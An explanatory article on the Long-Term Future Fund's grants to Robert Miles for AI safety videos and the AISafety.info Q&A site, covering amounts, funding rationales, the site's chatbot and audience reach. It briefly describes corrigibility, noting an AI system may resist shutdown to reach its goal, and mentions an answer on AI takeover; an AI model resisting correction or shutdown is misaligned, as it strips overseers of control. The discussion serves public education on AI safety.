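# The Long-Term Future Fund's grants to Robert Miles for AI safety videos

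## Who is Robert Miles, and what did the Long-Term Future Fund pay him to do?

Robert Miles makes YouTube videos that explain AI alignment to viewers with some technical background. Between 2019 and 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) awarded him five grants totaling $357,537. Most of the money was for his videos and related outreach. One grant went to AISafety.info, a question-and-answer website he founded, originally called Stampy. The LTFF is part of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out where money or effort will do the most good. It made mostly small grants to people and projects working on catastrophic risks, especially risks from AI.

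AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend. Engineers train a modern system against some measure of success rather than writing its goals line by line, and the system can learn to score well on that measure while doing something nobody wanted. Alignment is the technical core of AI safety, a wider field that also covers policy and misuse.

### Miles's work

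Many viewers know Miles as a guest on Computerphile, a YouTube channel about computer science. He has discussed logical uncertainty (how to assign a probability to a mathematical statement before anyone has proved it) and corrigibility, which is an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. Corrigibility is a problem because a system with almost any goal has some reason to resist, since it can't reach the goal once it is switched off. Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who wrote up the first grant in the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), called corrigibility "incidentally, a term Rob came up with". Habryka made the remark in passing and didn't trace the term's history, but it does place Miles closer to the research than most people who make videos about it.

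His own channel, Robert Miles AI Safety, goes further into the technical material. *Ep 12* (2024), a podcast interview with him about education and advocacy, lists some of the channel's topics. They include the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system can be highly intelligent and have more or less any goal; instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals lead to the same intermediate steps, such as gathering resources; and inner misalignment, where training produces a system whose goal differs from the one its designers trained it on.

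Miles also reads the podcast edition of the Alignment Newsletter, a research digest by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. One episode is Shah's *Four technical topics for which Open Phil is soliciting grant proposals*. Miles's role at AISafety.info had become "mostly" advisory by 2025, according to *Focus*, an assessment of his projects for potential donors.

### How the fund turned a recommendation into a payment

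In 2019 the LTFF was one of several funds inside EA Funds, which the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) ran. A few fund managers, most of whom had other jobs, read the applications and could recommend grants, but they had no power to pay them out.

In the round that included Miles, the managers took applications for about a month. They reopened applications for another two weeks after receiving an unexpected donation of about $715,000, roughly four fifths of what the round eventually paid out. They voted independently and agreed on a list of grants through discussion. The manager most enthusiastic about a grant usually wrote up the reasons for it. For Miles, that was Habryka, who also ran the discussion site LessWrong. The list then went to CEA for approval.

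CEA approved Miles's $39,000 but did not approve two other grants the managers had recommended, together worth $48,000. One was $20,000 for Lauren Lee, who wanted to work on preventing burnout among people in the movement. Her application failed the legal requirements for grants to individuals, and when the managers recommended a revised version in the following round, CEA turned it down as outside the fund's historical scope. A private donor paid for her project instead. The other was $28,000 to give copies of a Harry Potter fan fiction about rationality to mathematics olympiad contestants, which a private donor funded before CEA had decided. Habryka wrote that grantees had to spend the money on the project they had applied with, within whatever legal limits CEA set, but that his own hopes for a grant did not restrict them further.

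The fund later dropped fixed rounds and began taking applications at any time, as Bergal, Habryka and colleagues announced in *July 2021* (2021). By 2022 it was receiving about 69 applications a month. In *April 2023*, Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) put the acceptance rate from January 2022 to April 2023 at 37.4%, or 50% excluding applications that managers rejected at first glance.

They also explained how the fund set stipends. A manager would estimate what the applicant could earn for similar work in industry, take about 70% of that, and compare it with the sum requested. If the two were close, the applicant got the requested amount. If not, the manager might adjust the figure, and was more willing to lower it than raise it. The fund's chair and the director of EA Funds then reviewed the amount. Managers used the 70% rule mainly for new and unproven people, so it may have had little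 effect on the stipend for Miles, who by then had a record with the fund.

Since 2019, EA Funds has changed its legal home and then merged back into CEA. Under the terms in *EA Funds and CEA are merging*, fund managers still recommend grants, and CEA still checks them for due diligence and legal compliance.

### Who gave the money

Anyone could donate to the LTFF through EA Funds. In 2020 EA Funds asked donors how likely they were to recommend the fund to a friend or colleague, and the average answer was 6.5 on a scale of 1 to 10. The Long-Term Future Fund's *Long Term Future Fund September 2020 grants* (2020) reports that some donors were surprised at how many of the grants concerned AI, and some would have preferred established, reputable institutions. The managers kept funding individuals and small projects, a category that includes Miles and his YouTube channel. They argued that private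 donors can't easily pay a lone researcher and that the big foundations are less active at that scale.

The fund relied more on large donors as it grew. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave $675,000 in 2021 through another grantmaker, the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The LTFF's chair, Asya Bergal, wrote in the payout report on the grants of late 2021 (*December 2021*, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues) that small donors would probably no longer be enough and that the fund would rely mainly on larger ones. Open Philanthropy, a large foundation that also employed Bergal, supplied about 45% of the LTFF's funding in 2022. In 2023 the fund was trying to depend less on Open Philanthropy, which agreed, as a transitional measure, to add two dollars to every dollar from small donors, up to $3.5 million. Nobody can trace a particular grant to a particular donor, but the later grants to Miles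 came from a fund that a few institutions had largely financed.

### The five grants

| Date | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | $39,000 | Video content on AI alignment |
| September 2020 | $60,000 | Videos on AI safety; communication and media support for AI safety organisations |
| January 2022 | $82,000 | Videos and podcasts; building a community to help newcomers |
| March 2023 | $54,962 | More fellows for the AISafety.info Distillation Fellowship |
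| July 2023 | $121,575 | One-year stipend |
| **Total** | **$357,537** | |

Leaving out the fellowship, which paid people to write for the website, the total is $302,575.

Some rows are better documented than others. The fund's payout reports, its public accounts of what it gave and to whom, confirm the grants of 2019, 2020 and March 2023, which total $153,962. The $82,000 grant from January 2022 should appear in the report that Bergal and colleagues published in 2023, which covers that month, but Miles's name occurs there only once, next to the fellowship money. The grant may have been left out by request, since 52 grantees, with $1.41 million between them, had asked the fund not to publish reports on their grants. The fund's web page, as reproduced by the aggregator Granted AI, also lists a one-year stipend for AI safety videos, podcasts and community-building under "featured grants with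 outstanding outcomes", without a name or sum. So a grant of this kind very probably existed, but its exact amount and date are less certain. The July 2023 stipend falls after the period covered by the 2023 report, and its amount is also less certain than the three that the payout reports confirm.

No grants to Miles are known from 2021 or from after July 2023. The report for August to December 2021 lists none, though it omits two grants at the recipients' request. The fund was still making grants in the second quarter of 2025, according to a copy of its grants data that Longterm Wiki's *Grant* draws on. Miles may still have had funding by then, since *Focus* described him in 2025 as not urgently short of money but due to "reapply soon". It is unclear whether that meant reapplying to the LTFF or to another funder.

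None of the five descriptions mentions stampy.ai, the website's earlier address. Only the description of the fellowship grant refers to the site, under the name AISafety.info. Some of the 2022 "community" money may have supported Stampy, but the wording is unclear.

Miles's 2019 application set out three aims. He wanted to convince bright, technically minded young people that AI safety is a real and growing research field with hard open problems. He wanted to give people already in the field good explanations to share, so that they didn't have to write their own. He also hoped the work would push him to read the papers properly and become a technical researcher himself. The 2020 grant added helping AI safety organisations with media, though Habryka regarded it as mostly a renewal.

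### How large the grants were

Miles's first grant, $39,000, was an ordinary size for the fund. In the 2019 round, the fund paid $875,150 to 21 recipients. Miles received about 4.5% of that, slightly less than the average, and his grant was the ninth largest. (Totals of $923,150 for the round include the two grants that CEA did not approve.) The largest grant, $150,000, went to the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning.

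His share was larger in the September 2020 report, where his $60,000 made up about 18% of the $327,900 in regular grants. Only two recipients got more, at $75,000 each: the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, and AI Impacts, which studies how AI is likely to develop. But the round was small. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021), the fund spent $1.4 million over the whole of 2020, which brings his share back to about 4%.

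The fund then grew much faster than Miles's grants. It paid out $12.16 million across 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023. The fellowship money was less than 0.5% of that total. Adding the $82,000 grant brings the share to about 1.1%, assuming the fund counted that grant in the same period.

The July 2023 stipend was the largest of the five and came when the fund was short of money. The fund had $992,870.53 in reserve on 3 July, about one month's spending. It had raised its bar for grants at the end of 2022, and had put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of those that still cleared it. If the amount and date are right, the stipend was equal to about an eighth of the reserves. The managers were rejecting or delaying many other grants, so they presumably did not consider Miles a borderline case, although they may have made the decision before the shortage was at its worst.

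The LTFF made more than 820 grants over its lifetime, totalling just under $35 million, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (Lundin, 2026). Miles received about 1% of the money. His average grant was around $71,500, well above the fund's average of roughly $42,000.

### The fund in 2026

The LTFF is closing. Its managers announced this on the day a successor launched, which the EA Forum's *Transformative AI Fund* (2026) gives as 11 August 2026. Caleb Parikh, who led the fund at the end, explained the decision in the fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026). Few others made grants in AI safety when the LTFF began in 2017. Several funders now do so on a large scale, and the managers felt they had more useful things to do with their time.

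Parikh also complained that many of the grants he was most excited about were legally awkward for CEA to make. One of his examples was grants to individuals rather than organisations. Lee's application for a grant of this kind had failed in 2019, while Miles's had succeeded.

About $3.7 million remained. The managers set aside around $2.8 million for existing applicants and other projects within the fund's remit. Much of that was to go through Lightcone Commons, a platform Habryka had recently started, where funders choose whose judgement to follow and split the cost of projects they both want to support. Its first round of grants has since been decided. The LTFF was also still due to receive some new money. In *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026), Giving What We Can promised it a share of donations received before October.

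The remaining $0.9 million or so was seed money for the successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time team under Lowe Lundin. Parikh did not want the new fund to use the old name, because he thought the LTFF's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people and a new team should earn its own. The new fund takes applications from individuals and organisations at any time. Lundin expects its grants to typically be below $150,000, as all of Miles's were.

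## Why did the fund make the first grant and renew it?

Oliver Habryka recommended the first grant because he thought Miles was the only person in the field who had become good at making videos, and because the videos introduced technical people to AI alignment in an accurate, non-confrontational way. In 2020 he recommended a renewal because the audience had grown and he still rated the work highly. He published his reasons both times, but nobody seems to have published reasons for the 2022 and 2023 grants.

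### What Miles asked for

Miles's 2019 application was mostly about recruitment. He wanted to present AI safety as a real field with hard problems and to let technical young people know that it was hiring. He also offered people in the field videos to replace technical documents that nobody would read, and he hoped the work would eventually make him a researcher too. Habryka's reasons for the grant relate to recruitment and sharing explanations, but he never discussed Miles's research ambitions. The fund therefore seems to have been paying for Miles's work as a communicator.

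Miles had applied once before, in the previous round, for money to make videos with RAISE, a project building an online course in AI safety. Habryka was sceptical of the product RAISE was developing, and thought Miles would do better to make his own videos and help other organisations with theirs. But this wasn't a condition of the 2019 grant. Habryka wanted Miles to feel free to continue with RAISE if he thought that was the most valuable thing he could do.

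### Habryka's argument in 2019

In the Long-Term Future Fund's report on the 2019 round, Habryka wrote that video can explain difficult ideas very well, citing 3Blue1Brown (a mathematics channel), CGP Grey and Khan Academy. Plenty of people were already writing explanations of the risks the fund cared about, but Miles was the only person he knew who had put serious effort into getting better at video. Miles was also already helping existing organisations make videos about their ideas.

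The three channels are weak evidence of how well another channel is likely to do, because they are among the most successful educational channels. Miles's existing audience, which Habryka also cited, is better evidence.

Most of the remaining argument is about how Miles did his outreach. Habryka saw AI safety as mainly a computer science problem and secondarily a moral or political position, and Miles presented it that way. A programmer watching the videos would hear about a problem in their own line of work. Miles also avoided tribal politics and didn't divide machine learning researchers into good and bad. That matters if the viewers he hopes to recruit are machine learning researchers or want to be.

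Habryka also thought that Miles put accuracy ahead of audience size because he wanted to interest future researchers. Miles often talked to people at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early alignment research organisation, about which concepts needed better explanations. Partly for that reason, Habryka didn't expect him to "take unilateral action", which presumably meant publishing material that others in the field thought harmful.

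These are largely reasons to think the videos would do no harm, and they would have mattered little to someone who only wanted to reach many people. Habryka evidently cared about who entered the field and what they believed when they arrived. The same concern came up again in 2020, this time explicitly.

### What the argument rested on

Miles had an advantage over most applicants because anyone could check a good part of this by watching his videos. Habryka told commenters that vetting a stranger properly took at least five extra hours, often ten, and that without such vetting he would expect the average grant to do more harm than good. Sempere (2021) reviewed the fund's early grants in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*. He kept most of his evaluations private but published the one on Miles because it used uncontroversial figures about a fairly public person.

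The claim that the videos would produce researchers rested on Habryka's judgement. He cited no survey and named nobody who had entered the field through the channel. Some bright viewers would plausibly follow up on what they had seen, but the 2019 write-up contains no estimate of how many.

He also didn't say what Miles would do without the money. He did consider this for the Center for Applied Rationality, which he thought might have to lay off staff without a grant. Miles also had income from Patreon, a site where fans pay creators directly, and one commenter had been thinking of supporting him there. The published reasons don't show whether the grant let him make videos he couldn't otherwise have afforded to make or made an existing career more comfortable.

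Habryka ended his write-up on Miles "pretty confident" that the grant was a good idea. In several of his other write-ups from the same round, he listed his doubts or stated what he would want to see before funding the person again, but he did neither for Miles.

The fund's managers and two advisers could each score an application from −5 to +5, and the group then discussed every application that at least one of them thought worth funding. Other managers therefore had a chance to object to Miles's grant, but only the reasons of the manager who wrote in its favour are public.

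### What commenters said in 2019

The 2019 report drew more than 240 comments on the EA Forum, some of them harsh. Commenters mainly criticized the plan to give Harry Potter fan fiction to mathematics olympiad contestants and the grant to Lauren Lee. One commenter went through more than 180 of the comments and counted four grants, totaling $138,000, that had drawn repeated and unresolved concerns, and Miles's grant was not among them.

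The grant had a couple of critics. One asked why the fund or MIRI didn't make the videos themselves, since they could surely do so quickly and for much less money. A CEA employee, writing in a personal capacity, replied that few people can write a good video script or present it well, that Miles already had an audience, and that most organisations do this kind of work badly. Another commenter called $39,000 for a year of his work "a bit of a steal", though Habryka didn't say in his write-up how long the money was meant to last.

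The other critic, who was anonymous, listed several grants as self-evidently absurd and described Miles's as money for "unsuccessful youtube videos". Habryka answered that the argument depended entirely on the word "unsuccessful", which the critic had done nothing to justify. Another reader pointed to Miles's large audience on Computerphile and said, fairly, that anyone calling the videos unsuccessful should define success, though Habryka hadn't defined it either.

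The replies show that the grant was popular with people who already knew Miles's work. They add little evidence about its effects, although one supporter said they had used the videos to introduce people to AI safety.

### The 2020 renewal

Habryka told commenters in 2019 that the fund lacked the time to follow up on its grants systematically. He planned to look closely at past results when grantees reapplied, partly because a new decision would then depend on them. Miles's renewal should therefore have included an evaluation of his first grant.

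The evaluation behind the renewal was thin. In the Long-Term Future Fund's September 2020 report, Habryka repeated most of his 2019 reasoning word for word. He added that the work had kept its quality and that average views seemed to have grown fivefold. He also wrote that he wouldn't be surprised if more than 15% of the people introduced to AI alignment in the previous year had discovered it through Miles's channel.

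Habryka's best guess may have been well below 15%, since a person can be unsurprised by an outcome and still think it less likely than not. He also didn't say what counted as being introduced to the topic. If watching one video is enough, a popular channel will account for a large share almost automatically, but the share could be quite different if people have to become interested enough to read further or change career. Habryka said he was very unsure how much engagement the views represented.

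His other reason was that he considered the videos among the best introductions to the subject, because they accurately conveyed what the field was about. Elsewhere in the same report, he wrote that field-building and explaining research clearly were particularly neglected. Miles's videos did both, so the grant fitted his view of where extra money would help.

### How a growing field could be a bad thing

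The renewal write-up also gave a reason the grant might turn out badly, which the 2019 write-up had not. Habryka thought that if the grant was a mistake, the most likely reason was that the field of AI alignment was growing too fast. He estimated "at least" a 5% chance that growth was harmful at the time.

He thought a larger field would be harder to coordinate. For instance, a few dozen researchers who know each other can agree to keep a dangerous result quiet much more easily than thousands of strangers can. He also thought bad ideas might become popular. Newcomers learn which problems are important from whoever is already talking, and a mistaken approach with enough followers can take up attention and money for years. And he thought too many people might join who lacked the background or talent to contribute much.

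Habryka had considered a similar risk in 2019, well before Miles's renewal, when he wrote up a grant to the researcher Alex Turner. Other researchers whose judgement he trusted were excited about Turner's line of work. Without their endorsement, he wrote, he would have worried that it would draw attention away from better approaches and dilute the field with dubious philosophical assumptions.

If the chance of harm is exactly 5%, the harm has to be 19 times as large as the benefit for the two to cancel out on average. At 20%, it has to be four times as large. Habryka gave only a lower bound for the probability of harm and didn't estimate the size of the harm or the benefit, so we can't tell from his numbers whether the grant was worth the risk. Still, given those numbers, someone who expects the harm and benefit to be of similar size could reasonably approve the grant. If growth is harmful,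 a channel that brings in 15% of newcomers does more damage than one that brings in 1%, so a bigger audience doesn't remove the risk.

Habryka answered that he trusted Miles. He expected Miles to think about these problems, to be careful about how he introduced people to the field, and to "take appropriate action" if outreach began to do more harm than good. Miles's regular conversations with researchers give this some support, since researchers would be the most likely to notice if newcomers were causing trouble.

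It is still a lot to ask one person to conclude that the work he spent years getting good at has become harmful, and then to give it up or change it. The signs of harm would probably be slow to appear and easy to dispute. Even if Miles did change course, viewers would keep finding his old videos unless he took them down. Trust in Miles was a reasonable basis for a $60,000 grant to someone with his record, but neither write-up describes a time when he held back a video or changed course because of such a concern.

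### Was he making enough videos?

In the comments on the 2020 report, a reader who enjoyed the videos raised a more practical objection, asking whether the $60,000 came with any requirements. Miles had put out only four or five videos on his channel in the past year. The reader suspected that if the fund advertised the same sum as a one-year job, it would find talented people who could make many more.

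Others pointed out that he had also made three videos for Computerphile and read the Alignment Newsletter podcast. One compared his output with that of well-known explainers, counting ten major videos each for 3Blue1Brown and CGP Grey in the past year and 14 for the science channel Veritasium. Another replied that 3Blue1Brown had averaged closer to 20 a year since 2015. Miles made fewer videos than any of them on either count, though he had to explain a young research field and also worked outside his channel.

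The better defence was that Miles's audience would be hard to replace. One commenter guessed that a newcomer would need three to ten years to build a similar one, or that the fund would have to pay an established YouTuber $300,000 to $1 million a year to risk losing viewers by covering AI safety. Those are rough guesses, but the basic point seems right, because a technically competent newcomer making 20 videos a year might have had very few viewers.

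Commenters also noted that the fund mostly chose among the applications it received rather than recruiting people for particular jobs. On that view, Miles only had to be better than the next applicant, not as productive as one could imagine him being. The original critic ended up "pretty convinced". I think this justifies funding him but doesn't explain why the fund couldn't have asked for more videos in return.

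### The bar for renewals

That December, when the Long-Term Future Fund (2020) took questions on the EA Forum, someone asked why it so rarely gave independent researchers a second or third grant. Adam Gleave, one of the fund managers, replied that the fund was happy to renew if the person was making strong progress and independent work was still their best option. He gave Miles as an example, along with Joe Collman, a researcher working on AI safety through debate. Most grants paid for one-off projects or career changes, so Gleave didn't expect most of them to need renewing.

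He added that the bar tended to be higher for renewals than for first grants because of hits-based giving, which means funding many risky projects in the hope that a few large successes will make up for the failures. Such a fund will make a first grant to a project that will probably fail. By the time the person reapplies, the managers have seen some results and don't want to fund something that clearly isn't working.

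Miles could pass that test fairly easily, because he had kept releasing videos and their audience had grown. But the policy as Gleave described it mainly filters out visible failures. It doesn't require evidence that a project has achieved its ultimate aim, which for Miles was to bring capable people into alignment research.

Gleave was also personally wary of long-term independent work, and wanted a compelling case that no organisation would suit the applicant. Miles could probably have made that case, because if Habryka was right that nobody else in the field had Miles's skills, there was no obvious team for him to join.

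### The later grants

No argument for the January 2022 grant or the July 2023 stipend appears to be public. The fund's report lists the March 2023 money for the AISafety.info fellowship with little more than its purpose. It is unknown whether the managers still believed Habryka's 2020 argument or had found better evidence for it.

This probably reflects changes at the fund more than anything about Miles. Habryka's write-ups were already getting shorter by the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2020* report (2020), in which he explained that the pandemic had disrupted his plans and that he had decided to spend less time on the fund. By late 2021 the fund was making many more grants, and Bergal and colleagues expected to publish one sentence about most of them and more about the larger or more interesting ones.

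Grantees could also decline a public report. In November 2021, two months before the next grant to Miles, abergal and Jonas_ (2021) announced in *Public reports are now optional for EA Funds grantees* that doing so would very rarely hurt an individual's chances of getting money. There is no evidence that Miles declined one. EA Funds later launched a public database of its grants, which gives the recipient, the amount and a short project summary, but not the detailed reasoning of the old reports.

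Someone speaking for the fund later listed communications work, such as Miles's videos, among the areas of its grantmaking that would be worth evaluating in retrospect.

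## What is Stampy, and what did the fund's money do for it?

Volunteers built the software for Stampy, the question-and-answer project behind AISafety.info, and wrote its early answers. The LTFF's fellowship grant of March 2023 paid for extra writers. Two larger grants to Miles may have helped the site too, but it isn't clear how much.

### From YouTube comments to a website

The project started in about 2020 and developed on Miles's Discord server, a set of chat rooms for his followers. According to second-hand accounts, it began with a bot that copied questions from the comments on his YouTube videos into the chat, where volunteers drafted replies. The name comes from a thought experiment, which Miles explained on Computerphile, about a machine so good at collecting stamps that it endangers everyone.

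A reply under a video mostly helps the person who asked, so the volunteers also kept questions and answers on a wiki for reuse. *Student project for engaging with AI alignment* invited students to write and organise entries there and to give feedback on the prototype software. The team found more questions by running EA Forum threads where people could ask anything about AI safety, however basic.

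The answers were published at stampy.ai. Some people told the team that serious readers wouldn't take Stampy seriously, so the team made a more sober version, which eventually moved to AISafety.info. The playful version stayed online too. By April 2023 the project had three parts, which AISafety.info's *AI Safety + Alignment Q&A Chatbot* (2023) lists as the Discord bot, the site of edited answers, and a search system with a chatbot.

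### How a question becomes a published answer

Suppose a viewer asks under a video why people couldn't just switch a dangerous AI off. Originally, the bot would post the comment on Discord, where volunteers would work out a reply. If the question seemed likely to come up again, someone could write it up for the wiki.

On the later site, readers can type a question into a search box instead of posting it in the comment section. If no existing answer fits, they can ask the editors to write one, as AISafety.info explained in *Stampy's AI Safety Info New Distillations 1* (2023). A writer drafts the answer in a Google document and tags Discord volunteers for feedback. When the draft seems ready, the writer calls in a reviewer, and the answer can then be published. Every published answer has an edit button that opens the document, so a reader who spots a mistake can comment on the exact sentence.

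Opening a question on the site brings up related ones. *AI Safety Info Distillation Fellowship*, the AISafety.info post that announced the first paid writing programme, argued that this avoids a common problem with FAQs. Long ones are hard to search, and short ones often leave out what the reader wants to know. The search box matches meaning as well as wording, so someone who types "why not pull the plug?" may find an answer about switching an AI off.

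### The bot's modules and the stamp votes

The Discord bot consists of modules, small programs that each handle one kind of message. When a message comes in, each module scores how well it can respond, and the bot uses the module with the highest score. A module that looks up answers might score high on "What is corrigibility?" and low on a request for a joke. Volunteers can therefore add a new module without rewriting the old ones. Like the story of the YouTube comments, this description is second-hand.

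The evidence for the voting scheme is better, because the fellowship announcement names it. People on the server react to a helpful message with a stamp, and a system called EigenKarma turns the stamps into scores. A stamp from someone with a high score counts for more than one from a newcomer. PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages, similarly ranks a page highly if other highly ranked pages link to it.

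In a simple version, each voter's score is shared out among the people they have voted for:

*B's score = the sum, over all voters A, of (A's score × the share of A's stamps that went to B)*

A voter with a score of 100 who gives you a quarter of their stamps adds 25 points to your score, while a voter with a score of 4 who gives you all of theirs adds only 4. Everyone's score depends on everyone else's, so a computer has to solve for all of them together. Such systems usually start from a few people the group already trusts, because otherwise a handful of new accounts could vote each other to the top. Stampy's formula may differ in its details.

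The project used these scores to help judge how well fellowship applicants gave feedback. That seems reasonable, since regulars can tell who has improved their drafts. The scores are less useful for checking whether an answer is true, because people who learned the subject from the same sources can all respect someone who shares their mistake.

### The chatbot

Editors can't answer every possible question, so the team built a chatbot for the unusual ones. A LessWrong user, ArthurB, had offered $5,000 for a conversational program that would take people quickly through the common bad arguments about alignment. *Introducing AlignmentSearch* presented an early such chatbot, and the chatbot's developers later sent users to the version on Stampy's site.

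According to AISafety.info's *How does the Stampy chatbot work?*, the program searches a library of texts on AI safety for passages relevant to the question. It puts those passages into the prompt of a large language model, with an instruction to summarize them, and shows the reader the summary with links to the sources. The library includes research papers and posts that meet a minimum score on LessWrong, the EA Forum and the Alignment Forum. When the team announced the chatbot, it ran on OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, a model now long outdated.

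This method, retrieval-augmented generation, lets the model draw on specialist material that may have barely appeared in its training data. The team can also add a new paper to the library without retraining the model. After each generated answer, the chatbot suggests follow-up questions that have edited answers written by people.

The chatbot is known to make things up sometimes. It can misread a passage, combine two passages into a claim that neither supports, or fill a gap with something that only sounds right. *AI Safety Chatbot*, the announcement, explains that each passage stays attached to its source so that the answer can link to it. The developers were also experimenting with the prompt and trying to keep poor articles out of the library.

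If the chatbot attributes a claim about shutdown to a particular paper, the reader can follow the link and check whether the claim is there. But the chatbot can link to a real paper and still misstate what is in it, and a beginner may struggle to tell from a technical paper whether the summary is fair. Beginners are also the least likely to notice that an answer sounds odd. A form for reporting faults in Stampy asks for the question, the generated answer and the citations, which should let a developer work out whether the search found the wrong passages or the model garbled the right ones.

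### What the fellowship paid for

The Distillation Fellowship paid people to turn technical material into short, readable answers. The first round, announced in February 2023, offered up to five writers $2,500 a month for three months of full-time editing. Applicants had until 6 March to show their skills by writing or improving answers on the site. Rick Schwall of Saving Humanity from Homo Sapiens, a small funder, had approached the team and offered to pay for the fellowship.

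AISafety.info announced a second round for July to October 2023, with at least five places on the same terms. It also planned a weekend "write-a-thon" in June with Apart Research, a group that runs AI safety hackathons. Participants could take a question from a suggested list or search for one already in progress.

The fellows answered questions such as what a subagent is and how a superintelligent AI could use the internet to take over the physical world. One of their updates on AISafety.info linked to 25 answers from about a month's work. By 5 October, just after the second round ended, the site had 280 answers live and hundreds more in draft, according to AISafety.info's *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch*.

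It is unclear how many of the 280 answers the fellows produced. The site already had some answers when the first round began, volunteers kept writing, and the fellows spent part of their time improving old entries. The two funders had by then given about $101,000 for the fellowships, or roughly $360 for each answer on the site. Each new answer probably cost more, though the money also paid for revisions and drafts.

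### Which money came from the LTFF

AISafety.info's *Creating an interactive FAQ to explain existential risk from AI to all*, an application on the crowdfunding site Manifund, gives the project's own account of its funding in 2023. Together with the LTFF's reports, it shows fairly clearly which parts of the project the fund paid for.

| Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Saving Humanity from Homo Sapiens | About $46,000 | Writing fellowships |
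| LTFF, to Miles (March 2023) | $54,962 | Additional fellows |
| LTFF, to Miles (2023) | $121,575 | Miles's stipend, contractors and expenses, for videos and several other projects including the site |
| LTFF, to Alignment Ecosystem Development | $99,330 | About 15 projects, including the site |
| Lightspeed Grants | $75,000 offered | Another fellowship |

If all of the March grant went on stipends, it would cover about seven fellows at $7,500 each for three months. It may have enlarged the first group, paid for the second, or both. Stipends for five first-round fellows would have cost $37,500, leaving little of the Saving Humanity money for a second group, so the LTFF probably paid for most of the second group.

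Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) explain the $121,575 grant in *May 2023 to March 2024*. It included a $71,000 stipend for Miles and about $50,000 for contractors and other expenses. The money supported the site, videos, podcasts, help for researchers with communication, and an online community for newcomers. There is no breakdown of spending by activity. The community-building money in the 2022 grant may also have helped the site indirectly, since people wrote it on Miles's Discord server.

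Alignment Ecosystem Development is a separate nonprofit that maintains websites and other shared resources for the field. Its grant included $66,000 for 1.25 full-time-equivalent staff. Habryka supported it partly because one of its leaders, known as plex, had helped run Miles's Discord server. Two other managers who looked closely at the application doubted that it met the fund's standard. Some managers thought the organisation had taken on too many projects, and worried that newcomers who saw its work first would be unimpressed with AI safety. The grant passed on a vote.

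Developers did most of the site's programming unpaid, in their free time. When the team wrote its Manifund appeal, its larger application to Lightspeed for a paid development team had not succeeded.

### How useful is it?

Nobody appears to have published a study of whether readers understand AI safety better after using the site, or how many go on to work in the field. The nearest thing to an evaluation comes from Zhang and colleagues, who thought Miles's work outside YouTube, taken as a whole, was unlikely to be as valuable as his videos. The manager who investigated the grant still believed this work was worth much more than the weakest projects the fund was supporting. They admitted that it was hard to assess, partly because some of it consisted of private advice to researchers. Because the judgement covers all of this work together, it doesn't show whether the website was a good use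 of $54,962.

On Manifund, a commenter asked what kinds of people used the site and how it helped them. Steven Kaas, who led the fellows, replied that it had received 15,000 unique visitors in the past 30 days, but that this was little guide to the longer term. The team hadn't yet tried hard to promote it. Elsewhere, a team member put the traffic at about 20,000 a month across the project's addresses. These 2023 figures seem to be the latest available, and they don't show how long visitors stayed.

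The few reader comments on the October launch were more informative. One reader said the opening section would mean almost nothing to a person new to AI, because it described systems as becoming "increasingly capable" without explaining at what. Another liked the content but found that the page filled up with questions that were hard to close again. The team accepted both points. Both problems can be fixed, but they matter for a site meant to welcome beginners.

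The team acknowledged that the project might never attract enough readers to justify its cost. It also acknowledged that the project might persuade people that AI will be enormously powerful without persuading them that alignment is hard, and that some of them might then decide to build it. Habryka had worried in 2020 about what newcomers would take from Miles's videos, and a site with many writers is harder for one careful person to oversee.

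### The site in 2026

The project was still publishing in early 2026. The Alignment Research Feed lists an AISafety.info answer dated 26 February on representation theorems, a topic in decision theory.

Stampy's finances look much weaker than in 2023. AISafety.info's *Keep Stampy Alive*, an undated fundraising page, opens by warning that "Stampy is about to die". The project had cut its usual spending of about $12,000 a month to $6,000 with what it called a skeleton crew. At the old fellowship rate, $6,000 a month would pay for two people. The page showed $395 raised of the $40,000 the team wanted for three or four more months, in which it hoped to improve the chatbot, make videos and translate articles.

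## How many people did the videos reach, and were the grants a success?

Miles's channel reached far more people per video after the first grant than before it, and the fund paid roughly ten cents a view. By September 2025, viewers had watched the channel for about 46 million minutes in total. A few people say they work in AI safety because of his videos, but nobody knows how many others there are, or how many of them would have joined the field anyway. The grants seem to have succeeded at reaching the right kind of viewer, and they probably succeeded at recruiting researchers too.

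### The audience since 2019

When Habryka wrote up the first grant in early 2019, videos on the channel averaged about 20,000 views. By September 2020, when he wrote up the renewal, they usually got more than 100,000. Sempere counted nine new videos in the two years after the first grant, with an average of 107,000 views.

The channel had 145,000 subscribers in March 2024, and its most popular video had about 600,000 views, according to Pour in *Education & advocacy for AI safety w/ Rob Miles (YouTube host)*. The most recent count is probably 167,000 subscribers, from *YouTube Influencers*, a listing by Stormy AI, which sells marketing tools. The listing is undated but mentions a book due in April 2025, so the channel may have many more subscribers in 2026.

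Stormy AI also gives Miles's channel an average of 168,500 views over 30 videos, slightly more than its number of subscribers. Machine Learning Street Talk, a technical AI podcast with 201,000 subscribers, averages only 19,200. Some of that gap comes from how rarely Miles publishes. If the 30 videos are his latest, they go back years and have had more time to collect views than the last 30 episodes of a busy podcast, which can all come out within a few months.

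None of these figures include Computerphile, where many people first see him. Miles has estimated that viewers spent another 97 million minutes on his AI videos there, about twice the total for his own channel.

### Sempere's review of the early grants

In June 2021 Sempere looked at the outcomes of the fund's grants from November 2018 and April 2019. He wanted to get most of the value of a full evaluation in a fraction of the time, so he searched briefly for each grantee on Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum, and mostly didn't contact them. He left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest, and sorted the other 23 into five grades.

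| Grade | Grants | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
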